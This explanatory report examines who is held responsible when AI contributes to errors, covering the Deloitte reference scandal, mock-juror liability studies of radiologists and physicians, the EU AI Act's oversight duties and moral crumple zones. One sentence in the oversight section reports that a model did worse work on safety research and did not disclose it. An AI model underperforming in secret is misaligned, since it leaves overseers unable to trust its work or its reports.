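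Deloitte and its client also disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had informed the client of the cause of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never mentioned generative AI, and asked the firm to correct its statement in writing.

The case fits Elish's argument poorly because Deloitte controlled the references and could have looked them up. The firm also paid, and no one blames an individual employee in the released letters. The letters cannot show whether Deloitte blamed a junior employee internally, which could still have created a moral crumple zone.

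Shi and colleagues write that accountability requires authority, traceability and consequences. The department's contract with Deloitte gave it authority to demand repayment, outsiders could trace the errors by looking up the references, and the refund was a consequence. Jobseekers had no contract with Deloitte, so they would have found it much harder to hold the firm to account if mistakes in the review had harmed them.

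Failures like this are useful for studying how responsibility works, but they cannot show how often AI causes errors in consultants' reports. This case became public because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the reports in which AI caused no such trouble. Errors that outsiders can detect are also more likely to become public. Anyone with a library catalogue can discover that a book does not exist, but few people outside the department could have checked the AI's analysis of its code, so the lack of a scandal about that analysis is weak evidence that it was sound.

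### How mock jurors judge radiologists who disagree with an AI

The trauma doctors in the earlier experiment feared legal trouble if they went against an AI. Researchers have tested whether that fear is reasonable by asking members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about an AI. The table shows how many sided with the patient in the brain case.

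| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with information on how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI detected the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the differences come from what participants knew about the AI. Participants were much less supportive of the radiologist when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn the AI's error rates.

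How a radiologist works with the AI also affects whether people side with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. Penn State reports that the researchers had used the same invented case in their earlier work, so the results can be compared, and an independent first reading seems to bring the radiologist's risk back to roughly what it would be without an AI.

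Hospitals could use this result by asking radiologists to record an opinion before they see the AI's. The record would also help to distinguish the AI's influence from coincidental agreement, which was not possible from the clot-detection tool's logs. But a second reading takes time, and the record could count against a radiologist who changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's incorrect one. The experiment did not test how jurors would judge that radiologist.

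In both experiments, a radiologist missed a real abnormality. Neither tested a lawsuit over unnecessary treatment after a radiologist accepted a false flag. If radiologists learn only that juries punish them for rejecting correct flags, they may start accepting flags they doubt.

### Standard and unusual treatment

The comparison between following an AI and following standard practice comes from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Legal scholars had warned that physicians would risk liability if they followed AI advice that departed from standard care. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave US adults one of four versions of a chemotherapy case similar to the example above. The AI recommended either a standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in all four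 versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new participants in the US and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts do not use juries and usually appoint medical experts to advise on malpractice cases. The table shows the average ratings.

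| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Every group rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, physicians who accepted the advice were rated about the same as those who rejected it, which gives little support to the scholars' warning. The pressure to follow an AI seems strongest when its advice is also standard practice. That is a problem when a patient needs unusual treatment and the physician has noticed but the AI has not.

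The size of this pressure is uncertain. Among US adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 1.9 points in 2020 and 0.7 in 2023. The gap may have shrunk because people became more tolerant of physicians who disagree with an AI, or because the two samples differed in other ways.

The fixed outcome limits what these experiments can show about a physician's overall risk. Participants never read about a physician who rejected the AI's advice and saved the patient, because that patient would have no reason to sue. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician who is sure that standard advice will cause harm may still do best to reject it. If the worse dose in the example at the start of this section had a 15% risk of harm, its overall risk of liability would rise to 4.5%, and it would no longer be the legally safer choice.

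Participants in all these studies read a short description and decided alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so the results are better evidence of the direction of legal pressure than of how often a physician would lose. They also do not show whether physicians know about this pressure and change their decisions because of it.

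### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to assign responsibility in advance when they use AI systems it classes as high-risk, whereas courts usually decide who was responsible after someone has been harmed. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, managing workers and assessing credit, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that only answers general questions from employees probably would not.

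As the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it may present a risk covered by the Act
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months
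- inform workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

For uses such as recruitment and credit, it must also tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Systems covered | When it applies |
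|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | All AI systems | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Human oversight, logs and information for workers | Recruitment, worker management, credit and other listed uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight, logs and information for workers | AI in medical devices and other listed products | From 2 August 2028 |

Even then, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore install a diagnostic AI in early 2028 and never come under the oversight duty, provided the design does not change significantly.

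The Act's duty on AI literacy already applies. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that other parts of the Act are also in force, including a ban, with limited exceptions, on AI that recognises emotions in the workplace.

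### Can a named overseer prevent errors?

Naming a human overseer does not give that person the time, information or authority to stop a mistake. *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a page from the University of Miami School of Law, describes the common assurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule a machine, and argues that shared control is more complicated in practice. Suppose an overseer has to approve 400 of an AI's decisions in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes five minutes. The overseer can check only 96 and must approve the other 304 on trust. An oversight rule could then create a moral crumple zone, because the overseer would be answerable for all 400, including those they had no time to check.

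Some organisations may treat human oversight as paperwork. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, teams asked to document this oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires more than a name on a chart, because the overseer must also have competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would fail this test if it named a nurse as overseer but did not let the nurse switch the system off. However, the duty does not mention time, and organisations remain free to decide how to use their staff and resources. Regulators might interpret "support" to include enough time to check, but they cannot enforce the duty until it applies.

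The experience of Urbanside's bone-age radiologists also illustrates that competence does not replace information. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research and had not disclosed this, so overseers there could not assume that the model shared their goal.

Logs could help an overseer show what they knew at the time of treatment, but a malpractice claim may come years later. Where no other law requires longer retention, a hospital that keeps logs for only the required six months could lose the evidence that would protect the overseer.

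Organisations can test whether their overseers are able to do the job by comparing the time a proper check takes with the time staff have, and by inserting known errors into test cases to see how many the overseers catch. They can also look at what happened to people who stopped the AI and turned out to be wrong. If those people suffered for it while colleagues who approved the AI's mistakes did not, overseers have a reason to let doubtful decisions through, even if they have formal authority to stop them.
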